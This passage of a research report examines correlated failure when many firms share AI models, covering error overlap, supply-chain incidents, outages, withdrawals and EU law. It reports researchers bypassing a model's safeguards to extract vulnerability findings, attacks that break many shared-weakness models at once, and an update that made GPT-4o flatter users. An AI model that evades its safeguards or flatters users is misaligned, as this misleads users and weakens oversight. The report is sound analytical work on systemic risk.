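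For this reason, the Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on systems of several AI agents, advises treating unanimous agreement on unfamiliar or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign. Ghanem proposes a more direct test of a checking model, in which the deployer compares how often the checker misses the first model's errors with how often it misses errors from unrelated sources. If it misses 30% of the former and 10% of the latter, the ratio is 3, and a general test would greatly understate how often the checker misses the first model's errors. Ghanem presents this as a way to test the idea, not as a finding.

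### Weaknesses that one attack can reach

For deliberate attacks, *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* proposes a separate measure called *systemic adversarial robustness*. It is the smallest number of different malicious inputs that together break a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models in the group.

With ten models and a target of 80%, an attacker must break eight. If one input breaks all eight, the score is 1/10, or 0.1. If each model needs its own input, the attacker needs eight inputs and the score is 0.8. A low score means that the models share weaknesses. Testing each model separately would not show this, because eight models break in both cases.

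The paper first tried the measure on small models that recognise handwritten digits. Groups whose members differed in both design and training scored higher than groups that shared a design. The next experiment tested distillation. It trained twenty varied models further on 240,000 images, all labelled by the same teacher model. Afterwards, attacks on single models succeeded about as often as before, but breaking 85% of the group took fewer inputs because the models' weaknesses had become more alike.

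The paper reports an effect in the same direction for language models. Groups distilled from DeepSeek-R1, or trained on answers attributed to Claude, had lower estimated scores than the groups they came from. DeepSeek distilled R1 into models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, and volunteers have trained open models from five developers on answers attributed to Claude. A deployer could therefore pick two models with different names and original developers that were both trained on the same model's outputs.

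These scores may be too high but not too low, because a better search might find a smaller set of inputs that does the same damage. A difference between two groups could partly reflect how well the search worked on each. The experiments also assume that the attacker can inspect the models' inner workings, which is realistic for open-weight models but not for a customer of a hosted model.

### Training models to err differently

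If models tend to make the same errors by default, a provider could try to make them differ on purpose. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether one dataset can yield several accurate models that rarely all misjudge the same person. It compares this with using a separate dataset for each model, which makes the models' errors independent.

When models are trained on the same dataset, the safety a second one adds depends on why they make mistakes. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to some unusual group, and the models learn from 1,000 past applicants. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the data contain nobody from that group, in which case every model trained on the data may reject its members, however many models there are. Cutting that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 applicants, and cutting it to 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and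 colleagues prove that the amount of data must sometimes grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to reduce the chance of a joint error to γ.

Other errors come from chance in the training process, such as a random starting point. Retraining on the same data with new random choices can produce a model that gets the person right. Cohen and colleagues show that this works for *replicable* training methods, which almost always produce the same model from different data samples if the random choices stay the same. Because the model depends mostly on those choices, each new set gives a nearly independent chance of being right, and the probability that all the models fail shrinks exponentially with their number.

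The theorems concern yes-or-no classification under idealised conditions, and Cohen and colleagues recommend the replicable approach only where replicability is needed anyway. Still, their distinction suggests that retraining language models with new random choices will not correct errors the models share because of gaps in the public text they all learn from.

### What a second provider protects against

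A second provider helps most against outages. Voting experiments provide little evidence on this, and Ron and colleagues explicitly excluded network outages from theirs. But a firm can't count on the same second provider as both a backup and a check. If it checks every decision with a second model, it loses the check whenever either provider goes down. It must then stop working or continue with one model, which in the payment example would raise unnoticed errors from 2.6% to 5% of payments. A third model would solve this but would cost more.

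The experiments with code suggest that a second model from another company gives limited protection against shared errors, and that the amount depends on which model is chosen. The least correlated pair in Nogueira and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain in groups of three and 69% in groups of five. One pair of weak models did worse than single programs when five versions voted. A firm can test a candidate by running it and the firm's current model on past cases and counting how often both fail on the same case, although a small sample will miss rare joint failures.

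Protection against attacks depends on how the firm uses the second model. An idle backup does not stop an attack on the main model, but the firm can switch to it afterwards if the same attack doesn't work on it. Splitting the work between two models can limit the damage to one model's share. If both models must approve an action, an attacker has to fool both, which is harder only if they don't share the weakness. A common teacher could do the most harm in this last setup, because the firm would be relying on a difference between the models that distillation had removed.

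A different kind of check may be more useful than a third language model. Ghanem points out that rule-based tools and mathematical proofs do not share a learned model's blind spots for the types of fault they cover. A fixed limit on payment size, for instance, still holds when every model has been fooled, but it stops only the kinds of mistake that somebody anticipated.

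## Surveys and audits: how widely the same models are used

A firm that tests a second model on its own past cases learns how often both models would have failed, but nothing about the models its competitors use. To study whole sectors, researchers have sent the same inputs to several companies' products and counted the shared failures, and supervisors have asked firms which models they use.

### Nine commercial systems

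The main audit is *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023). It covers nine systems that software developers could rent between 2020 and 2022. Three classified text as positive or negative (from Google, Amazon and Baidu), three identified the emotion on a face (from Google, Microsoft and Face++), and three recognised spoken commands (from Google, Microsoft and IBM). An earlier project had run each group of three on the same inputs every year, using eleven datasets in all.

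The share of inputs on which all three systems failed ranged from 0.2% to 18.1%, depending on the dataset. The third column of this table shows the rate expected if they failed independently, which is the product of their published error rates.

| Dataset | Best system's error rate | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
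| Facial expressions (ExpW) | 27.2% | 3.6% | 18.1% |
| Film reviews | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Chinese takeaway reviews | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

On every dataset, all three systems failed together at least about three times as often as independent systems would have. On most datasets, when the best system was wrong, both of the others were also wrong about half the time.

The systems improved over the three years, but this did little for the people whom all of them failed. When a system improved, 27% of the errors it could have corrected were on cases that both other systems also got wrong, but those cases made up only 10% of its gains. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system cut its error rate on the takeaway reviews by 2.5 percentage points. It corrected its mistakes on 78 reviews that all three systems had misjudged, but made new mistakes on 78 others that the other two already got wrong.

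Some of the overlap probably comes from hard inputs, an objection later researchers raised to the benchmark studies. Toups and colleagues checked this with face photographs that ten people had labelled. Joint failures were more common when the ten disagreed, but the systems also failed together on some photographs that people found easy. For difficulty alone to explain the overlap, about a quarter of the inputs would have to be roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average. Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared components were responsible, because the companies disclose so little about how they build their products.

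### Two dermatologists and two models

Toups and colleagues also compared models with people, using 656 photographs of skin lesions that biopsies had confirmed as malignant or benign. Two models and two board-certified dermatologists judged each one. The two models were both right or both wrong more often than expected by chance, and the effect was stronger for the two dermatologists.

This finding weakens the assumption that human decision-makers naturally make different errors. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and may mistake the same lesions for harmless ones. But the study compared two different models, whereas in a monoculture every clinic would use the same model and share all of its errors. Two dermatologists are also too few to represent the profession.

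On the darkest skin, both models were wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than independent models would have been, and on the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. A second opinion from another model was therefore least useful to patients with the darkest skin. By contrast, the overlap in the dermatologists' errors did not vary significantly with skin tone.

These older systems each did one narrow task and were last tested in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Toups and colleagues believed that companies were already rebuilding such products on the same few foundation models, which could have made their errors more alike. The benchmark studies of 2025 and 2026 tested much newer models, but on exam questions rather than in commercial products. Anyone can repeat the audit on a product that is sold openly. Credit scoring and payment screening are harder to audit because outsiders can't submit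 test cases to a bank's internal system.

### Using AI, sharing a provider and depending on it

Surveys of firms often blur three questions: whether a firm uses AI, whether it uses the same provider as other firms, and whether it would be in trouble without it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, asked about all three in a 2024 survey of about 120 firms:

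- **Use.** 75% of the firms were using AI, up from 58% in a 2022 survey. Foundation models accounted for 17% of the uses they listed.
- **Providers.** A third of the uses came from outside suppliers. The three most common suppliers made up 44% of the model providers that firms named and 73% of the cloud providers.
- **Importance.** Firms rated 16% of their uses as highly material to their business and 62% as of low materiality.

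Parliament's Treasury Committee cited the 75% figure in January 2026, when the survey answers were more than a year old. Eurofi's *How will AI transform financial services* (2025), a summary of a discussion among officials and financial firms, reports that over 75% of UK firms use AI "at scale". But the survey counted any firm that used AI, so the 75% could include a bank with one small pilot project.

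Even accurate answers to the three questions don't show how many firms would fail together. Suppose that 90 out of 100 banks use generative AI, 40 use provider A, and 20 use generative AI to process payments. These three percentages would be the same whether none of those 20 banks needs provider A to process payments or all of them do, so an outage at provider A could disrupt payments at anywhere from 0 to 20 banks.

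Firms can also report only the dependencies they know about, which may leave out a model that reaches them through a software vendor.

### What is known about euro-area banks

In May 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) described AI adoption by European financial firms as "in the early stages", according to Cyprus Mail's *AI's use in finance may need new rules, ECB says* (2024). The ECB already warned about herding and over-reliance on a few providers.

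By 1 October 2026, when ECB president Christine Lagarde gave a speech titled *Where AI risks meet*, nearly nine in ten significant euro-area banks were using generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. Significant banks are mostly the largest ones, which the ECB supervises directly. The article does not specify what counted as use, so a bank whose staff summarise documents with a chatbot could count the same as one that depends on it to answer customers. Most of the banks sampled in the ECB's earlier workshops used their own models for credit decisions and fraud detection, so the nine in ten probably include many that use generative AI for less important work.

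Lagarde also cited a 2026 survey in which 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. This figure is more relevant to the danger of simultaneous selling because these firms' AI can act with little human involvement, but it still doesn't show whether they use the same model.

Press accounts of the speech differ on who was in another sample. The Brussels Times reported that seven in ten EU securities market firms expected to invest more in AI. ECO's *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026) gives the same figure for listed companies, for the years 2025 to 2027. Listed companies include carmakers and supermarkets, so these are very different groups.

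The ECB returned to the subject on 18 November 2026 with a paper by Christian Weistroffer, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026). It concludes that institutions can be exposed to shared risks even when they use AI for different tasks, as EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reported. For example, if one bank used a model to assess borrowers and another bank used the same model to detect fraud, both would lose it in the same outage.

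The paper includes a new indicator of companies' exposure to AI. According to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztet az EKB* (2026), it uses descriptions of companies' activities to estimate how much AI could improve their business and how much it could threaten it. In a global sample, 19% of companies scored above average on both. The indicator does not measure how much AI a company uses, so a company that uses hardly any can score high on the threat because its competitors use a lot.

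Weistroffer's paper also cautions that AI surveys are not directly comparable because their definitions, samples and questions differ. Two European figures show how large the differences can be. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025. In an ECB survey at the end of that year, 38% of euro-area firms reported at least moderate use, according to Eunews' *Lagarde warns of an AI "bubble"* (2026). Moderate users are a subset of all users, so the two surveys must have covered different firms or defined "use" differently.

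| Figure | What it counts | Sample | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Any use of AI | About 120 UK financial firms | 2024 |
| Nearly 90% | Use of generative AI | Significant euro-area banks | Cited October 2026 |
| 5% | AI with autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades | Asset managers | 2026 |
| About 20% | Use of at least one AI technology | EU enterprises | 2025 |
| 38% | At least moderate use | Euro-area firms | End of 2025 |
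| 7% | Significant use | Euro-area firms | End of 2025 |

None of the figures in the table shows how many firms share a provider. The UK survey covered providers, but its 44% is a share of the suppliers that firms named, not of firms or critical services.

### Warnings and incident records

Supervisors' warnings rest more on the theory of common exposure than on data about which firms depend on which providers. The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) November 2024 report on AI listed dependence on a few outside providers among the main vulnerabilities, as summarised in BIS's *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025). The FSB's 2025 monitoring report found that authorities were still in the early stages of tracking AI and lacked common definitions. In the UK, the Bank of England's AI Consortium has discussed how provider concentration affects market stability, according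 to Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience*.

The European Systemic Risk Board, which Lagarde also chairs, warned in July 2026 that the most advanced models could shrink the time between an attacker's first use of a software flaw and large-scale automated attacks from weeks to hours. ECO reports that, in a simulated 32-step attack, models from late 2025 completed about a third of the steps and the newest models completed all of them. This matters for correlated failure because banks have to test a repair before they install it in an essential service. Most banks have time to do this if attackers need weeks to reach every bank with the same flaw, but few do if attackers need only hours.

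The ECB found that about a fifth of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside providers, as CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks, ECB says* (2026) reported. Malicious acts caused a relatively small share, and most of those did little damage. The ECB also saw a benefit in large providers, which often have the best access to advanced models and know how to use them for defence.

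These figures cover all outside technology, not just AI. They also do not show how many incidents affected several banks at once. Ten banks reporting the same supplier's outage would add as much to the total as ten banks reporting problems with ten different suppliers.

### Hospitals, public bodies and utilities

Data outside finance are thinner, and the best come from American hospitals. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models, for example to estimate which patients might deteriorate. Of those hospitals, 79% had models from the company that supplied their electronic health record system. A few companies supply most of these systems in the country, so many hospitals probably use the same models without having compared them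 with others.

One of those models shows what a shared error in medicine could look like. Hundreds of American hospitals used a tool from Epic, the largest medical records company, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on past patients of the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic disputed the analysis, and other hospitals may have had different results because they treat different patients and could set their own alert thresholds. Epic later reworked the tool and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data, which should make the copies less alike.

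Surveys of public administration mostly measure whether government bodies use AI, not which models they use. The UK's National Audit Office found in 2024 that 37% of 87 government bodies had deployed AI. The United States government publishes a more informative list of its agencies' AI uses. The 2024 edition had more than 1,700 entries, and agencies marked 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety, but the list does not consistently identify the underlying model. There appears to be no comparable public data on which models electricity, gas and water companies use.

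### Market shares

Figures on the market for language models are easier to find, but they come largely from parties with an interest in it. The most widely quoted is from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that holds a stake in Anthropic. In December 2025 it estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The estimate drew on a survey of about 500 people who make decisions about AI at American companies.

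If each company used only one provider, in proportion to these shares, two companies picked at random would have the same provider about 28% of the time (0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21²). The actual overlap is probably higher because many companies use several providers, and it could be much higher or lower within one sector. For example, if all the hospitals in a country bought the same records software, they could all depend on one model even if that model's share of the national market were small.

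Spending is also a poor guide to importance. A marketing department that generates thousands of images may spend far more than a control room that asks a model one question an hour, though the control room's use may matter much more. Open-weight models barely appear in spending figures because firms can download them for free.

### How to measure shared exposure

To estimate how many firms one outage would stop, a supervisor would need to know, for each critical service, which model and version it uses, which intermediaries supply the model to the firm, how long the service can run without it, and whether the firm has tested a substitute. No single party has all this information. A bank knows which of its services are critical, its software vendor knows which model the software calls, and the model's provider knows its direct customers but often not how they use the output.

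Financial supervisors are best placed to work out how many firms depend on the same model, because they can question banks, and financial firms in the EU already have to keep registers of their technology contracts. The registers would need a standard identifier for each model. Otherwise, one bank might list a cloud company and another a software vendor, and nobody would notice that both use the same model. Supervisors would also have to weight each firm by size, because a provider that serves five banks handling half the country's payments is a greater danger than one that serves fifteen banks handling a tenth of them.

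Measuring shared errors takes a different method, and the one in Toups and colleagues' audit could work. A central bank could send the same 1,000 invented payments to every bank's screening system and count the legitimate ones that every bank blocks. It would not need to know whose model each bank uses, so the test would work even if some dependencies were hidden. Toups and colleagues argue that some such monitoring may need public policy, because no single decision-maker can see the others' failures or is responsible for the combined result. The test would find only the kinds of error its designers had thought to include, and it would miss outages.

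For outages, supervisors could compare dated incident reports from all the firms they oversee. Large joint failures are too rare to be the main evidence. The twenty firms whose common cause occurs in 0.5% of weeks would have one only about every four years. Small disruptions are more frequent and can reveal the same link. If twelve banks' customer-service tools slow down in the same ten minutes, the banks probably share a supplier, even if their contracts don't show it.

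Health ministries could collect the same information from the few companies that sell hospital records software, which would be much quicker than surveying thousands of hospitals. Model providers could also publish how many customers they have in each sector, although that would leave out firms that use their models through other vendors. A complete map would be dangerous because it would show an attacker which model to target to disrupt the most hospitals or banks. Supervisors would have to keep the detailed version confidential and publish only totals, as they already do with much of what banks report about their lending.

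## Case reports: outages, withdrawals and compromised components

Until supervisors collect dated incident reports from the firms they oversee, the best records of joint failures are the accounts suppliers publish afterwards. One of the fullest accounts describes a failure of ordinary security software, with no general-purpose AI model involved.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, so a crash in Falcon crashes the whole computer. CrowdStrike updates Falcon with small files that describe new methods of attack. On 19 July 2024 it released a faulty one, Channel File 291. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required Falcon to examine 21 pieces of information, but Falcon's code supplied only 20.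 When Falcon looked for the twenty-first, it read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike checked such files automatically before release, but TechTarget reports that a flaw in the checking program let this one through.

CrowdStrike's faulty file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected devices, under 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Yet television stations went off the air, airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled appointments, as The Independent reported in *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. Failures on this small share of machines caused so much damage because CrowdStrike sells largely to big organisations, which ran Falcon on the computers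 behind check-in desks and appointment systems.

Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already loaded it. Many crashed at every restart before they could download a correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. A second security product would not have helped a computer that could not start. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of its Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. Recovery therefore took about ten days, although the faulty file was live for only 78 minutes. The percentages slightly overstate the recovery because they cover all of CrowdStrike's Windows customers, including those whose computers never crashed.

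### Outages at OpenAI and Anthropic

Hosted AI models should recover faster than this, because the provider repairs its own servers and every customer gets the repair at once. They did in the recorded cases, although the causes look similar.

At 11:36 pm Pacific time on 9 June 2025, a scheduled update to the operating system on OpenAI's servers restarted networking software, and many of the servers lost their connections. OpenAI reported that errors peaked at about 35% in ChatGPT and 25% in the API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models. The API recovered fully after about 13 hours and everything else after about 15. Recovery was slow partly because OpenAI had no emergency tool for restoring network connections quickly. It has since switched off automatic daily updates on these servers.

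A 25% error rate affects some deployers much more than others. Software that makes one request can retry it if it fails. An AI agent that makes 20 requests in a row without retrying would finish without an error only 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰), assuming requests fail independently.

The outage also disabled the AI features of Prepr, whose software other firms use to manage their websites. Pingoru's *OpenAI Service Disruption Notice* (2025), a copy of Prepr's status entry, gives a duration of 19 hours and 51 minutes. The notice opened about six hours after OpenAI's failure began and closed about ten hours after OpenAI had recovered. Prepr's staff may have updated the page late. A supervisor who matched incidents only by their start times would have missed the link to OpenAI's outage, although the notice names OpenAI.

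Anthropic's longest recent incident began on 25 March 2026. It lasted 9 hours and 10 minutes and affected both the API and Anthropic's own applications, according to Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). Anthropic announced a fix after 34 minutes, but the errors came back that afternoon and again in the evening. A deployer that had switched to a backup and returned when the fix was announced would have had to switch again. Pingoru's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) records an incident on 28 April that lasted an hour and a half and also affected Claude for Government, so public bodies and private firms lost service at the same time.

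Short incidents are common. International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* (October 2026) cites a monitoring service that counted 45 incidents at OpenAI in 90 days, one of which it rated major. The median incident lasted just under two hours. Pingoru's *Claude API Outage History* (2026) lists 104 incidents for Anthropic's API between 18 March and the start of October 2026, totalling about 40 hours, or a little under 1% of the time. That total overstates the downtime, because more than six of those hours were a delay in showing customers the credit they had bought.

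On 3 September 2026, a routing error at OpenAI took ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex offline for many users for several hours. International Business Times reported that Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok also had problems around the same time, but gave no cause. Users switching from ChatGPT may have overloaded them, or the companies may have been affected by a problem at a shared supplier.

### The Cloudflare disruption of November 2025

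On 18 November 2025, rival AI services failed together because they shared a supplier, Cloudflare. Its network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and filtering out attacks and bots (automated visitors). From 11:20 UTC, visitors to many of its customers' sites saw error pages. Cloudflare (2025) found that a change to a database's permissions had produced duplicate entries in a file that the bot filter reads. The file doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit, which crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software.

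During Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025, the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes measured errors at a large share of Cloudflare-dependent services within minutes (*Cloudflare Outage Analysis*, 2025). Most traffic recovered by 14:30 and everything by 17:06, according to Stas in Ops (2025), which summarizes Cloudflare's account. dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare's Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* lists ChatGPT, X and Spotify among the services that went down, and news coverage at the time also named Claude.

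Because the fault was at Cloudflare and not in the models, a firm whose staff used Claude's website as a backup for ChatGPT's could have lost access to both. Software that reached the same models without going through Cloudflare could have kept working.

None of these failures was an attack. At CrowdStrike, OpenAI and Cloudflare, the system that keeps every machine up to date also spread the fault to all of them. Releasing a change to a few machines first would have limited the damage in all three cases.

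### Withdrawals

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later. The US government had ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and took effect immediately, according to the company statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

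The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter to block their technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, a little over 18 days after the order. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, notes that access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds had not yet been restored that day. Anthropic had given priority to its own platforms.

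Substitutes were easy to find because Anthropic's other models stayed available, and few firms can have built an essential service on Fable 5 in the three days it was on sale. The same order against a model that had been on sale for a year would have done far more harm. Buying the model through several clouds gave no protection, because the suspension covered all of them. Using another company's model did protect firms, but only because the order named only two models, both Anthropic's. Anthropic reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic benefits if this is believed, but if it is true, a government that treated all such models alike would have withdrawn several providers' models on the same evening.

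A commercial dispute nearly led to another withdrawal. Cursor, a popular programming tool, lets users choose among several companies' models. After the rocket and AI company SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying its models on 12 November and would not provide new ones before then. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Its contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of owner.

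Cursor's users had 76 days' notice. They could switch to another model in the same tool, or buy access from OpenAI themselves and connect it to Cursor, as the market-research firm IDC pointed out in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Cursor said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic. IDC also observed that the withdrawal would help OpenAI's competing product, Codex. A provider that sells to its own rivals has a competitive reason to withdraw, apart from any safety or technical problem.

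The cutoff never happened. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended access past the deadline and announced a new agreement on 2 December. The agreement makes OpenAI's current models available in Cursor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, adds that OpenAI obtained stronger protections over the use of its models' outputs. Cursor still went about three months without receiving new OpenAI models such as GPT-6 Astra.

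Most withdrawals are routine retirements of old models. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the last day for GPT-5 and o3 in its API, with six months' notice. After that date, requests for either model will return an error, and versions that customers have fine-tuned will stop working on the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Firms that depend on GPT-5 will all lose it at once, but the notice lets each one switch beforehand, on a day that suits it. They all have to pay for the switch, but they avoid failing together. Firms that don't know which model their vendor's software uses could still fail at the same time.

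### The compromise of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free program that lets software send requests to many providers' models in one common format. Firms use it partly to make it easier to change providers, so it often holds the secret keys to a firm's accounts with several of them.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site for downloading Python code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) treats the attack as a supply-chain incident, and the suspected entry point was a security scanner used in the project's release process. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the malicious code stole passwords and keys and tried to spread to groups of connected servers. FutureSearch's staff, who first reported the attack to PyPI, found it because a mistake in the malware made it copy itself repeatedly until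 it crashed their system.

Sources disagree about how long the compromised packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) puts the first release at 10:39 UTC and says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026), by the security company Integrity360, puts their discovery at 11:48 and the block on downloads at 13:38, about three hours after the first release. If LiteLLM is right, the packages were gone before FutureSearch found them. The difference matters because many firms' systems automatically download the newest version of a program, so a longer exposure would probably have affected more firms.

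Firms could go back to an older version at any time, and LiteLLM found no sign of tampering in the previous 20. It also released a clean new version on 30 March. But a firm that had run either malicious version still had to assume that the attackers had its keys, and replace all of them. Using models from four providers gave no protection if the keys to all four were in the same program.

### The same wrong output at many firms

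This table sorts the cases by the four ways in which deployers can fail together.

| Way of failing together | Cases | Effect on several deployers at once |
|---|---|---|
| The model or a supplier becomes unavailable | CrowdStrike, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cloudflare, Fable 5, retirements; planned at Cursor | Well documented |
| The same errors appear everywhere | Part of the Cloudflare failure; lapses in quality at Anthropic and OpenAI | Faults well documented, harm to deployers hardly at all |
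| One attack works on many targets | LiteLLM, through a shared component and not through a model | Documented |
| Firms react alike although nothing has malfunctioned | None for language models; perhaps the rush to rivals on 3 September 2026 | Unproven |

Nearly all the entries concern unavailability. No published case shows one language model's wrong answer harming many deployers at once, although some come close.

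The older version of Cloudflare's traffic software kept running but gave every request a bot score of 0, at the bot end of the scale. As a result, customers who had set their sites to block bots all turned away real people at the same time. The scores come from a specialized machine-learning model, and the fault was in the file the model read, not in what it had learned.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three overlapping bugs in the systems that ran Claude had made some of its answers worse over the previous weeks. In the worst hour, one bug sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The bugs affected many customers in the same weeks, but the errors were scattered and differed from customer to customer. Anthropic did not estimate the harm they caused.

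In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in automated tests and small trials with users, but OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days. The fault pushed answers in the same direction for a very large number of people, though most were individuals using the chatbot, not firms that had built it into a service.

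The filter that allowed Fable 5 to return also makes the same errors for every customer. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Each time it blocks a request, the customer gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so customers can see and count these errors.

The closest case outside language models is Epic's sepsis tool. It is unknown whether other hospitals missed the same kinds of patients as the University of Michigan's hospital did, because few of them published a comparable test.

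### Why shared errors leave few records

The shortage of cases may mean such errors are rare or small. A very large error would probably come to light eventually through complaints or lawsuits, but the existing records would miss most of the smaller ones.

Status pages and outage trackers record whether a service responds, and trackers depend on users noticing faults. Trackers can be imprecise even about visible faults. On the morning of 1 December 2026, a fault affected only the pages where OpenAI's customers check their usage, yet more than 80% of the reports on one tracker were about ChatGPT, according to International Business Times. A credit score that is slightly too low produces no report, because neither the applicant nor the bank has the correct score to compare it with.

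A single firm may also have too few cases to see a change. Suppose a bank's filter wrongly blocks one payment in a thousand, and a model update by the provider raises the rate to 1.3 in a thousand. A bank with 10,000 payments a day goes from about 10 wrong blocks a day to 13, and nobody notices because the number already varies by about 3 from day to day. Twenty such banks together go from 200 to 260. That increase is about four times their normal daily variation, so anyone who pooled their records would see it on the first day. One bank alone would need about 20 days of records to see the change as clearly, and it would have to know which of its blocks were wrong.

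A firm that notices a problem will tend to blame its own instructions or data. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so a bad answer may disappear when an engineer tries to reproduce it. Anthropic's bugs took weeks to diagnose because they produced different symptoms at different times, the company's tests missed them partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited what engineers could see of customers' conversations.

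In Britain's Post Office scandal, people spent years treating a shared error as their own. Between 1999 and 2015, the authorities prosecuted more than 900 people who ran local branches, largely because a faulty accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. Many of the accused later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else had the problem. Horizon was ordinary software in a single organisation, which could have compared the branches' complaints, but nobody is in a position to do that when the users are competing firms.

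Firms also have reasons to keep quiet. A bank that publishes its model's mistakes invites claims from customers and questions from supervisors, and it gets nothing in return if its competitors stay silent about the same mistakes. Legal duties to report incidents help only after someone has recognised an error as an incident.

Google's retirement of its Gemini 2.5 models is a good opportunity to check whether a model change causes the same errors at several firms. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google planned to send requests for two of the models to newer ones from 1 December 2026. Customers' software would keep working but its answers would change, which no outage tracker would register. A firm that had kept a few hundred past requests, with answers it had checked, could run them again that day to see which ones now came out wrong. Several firms that did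 this could then compare their new errors.

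## Legal texts: whether the AI Act's "systemic risk" covers correlated failure

Suppose several firms compared their errors after a model change and found the same new ones. If the provider hosts the model, none of the firms could correct it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. In finance, the term refers to the breakdown of a whole system, and forty banks failing together would be a clear example. Article 3(65) of the Act instead ties the term to what the most advanced models can do. Whether a provider must consider joint failures among its customers depends largely on how lawyers read that definition.

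Article 51 separately determines which models the duties cover. A model can fall outside the duties no matter how many firms depend on it. Even when the duties apply, the provider may still be free to ignore correlated failures.

### Three requirements in one sentence

Under Article 3(65), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure*, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and have "a significant impact on the Union market". It must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model, through the companies that build products on it, to the people who use those products.

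Monoculture easily meets the propagation requirement, because a fault in a shared model passes to every vendor that builds on it, and from the vendors to their customers.

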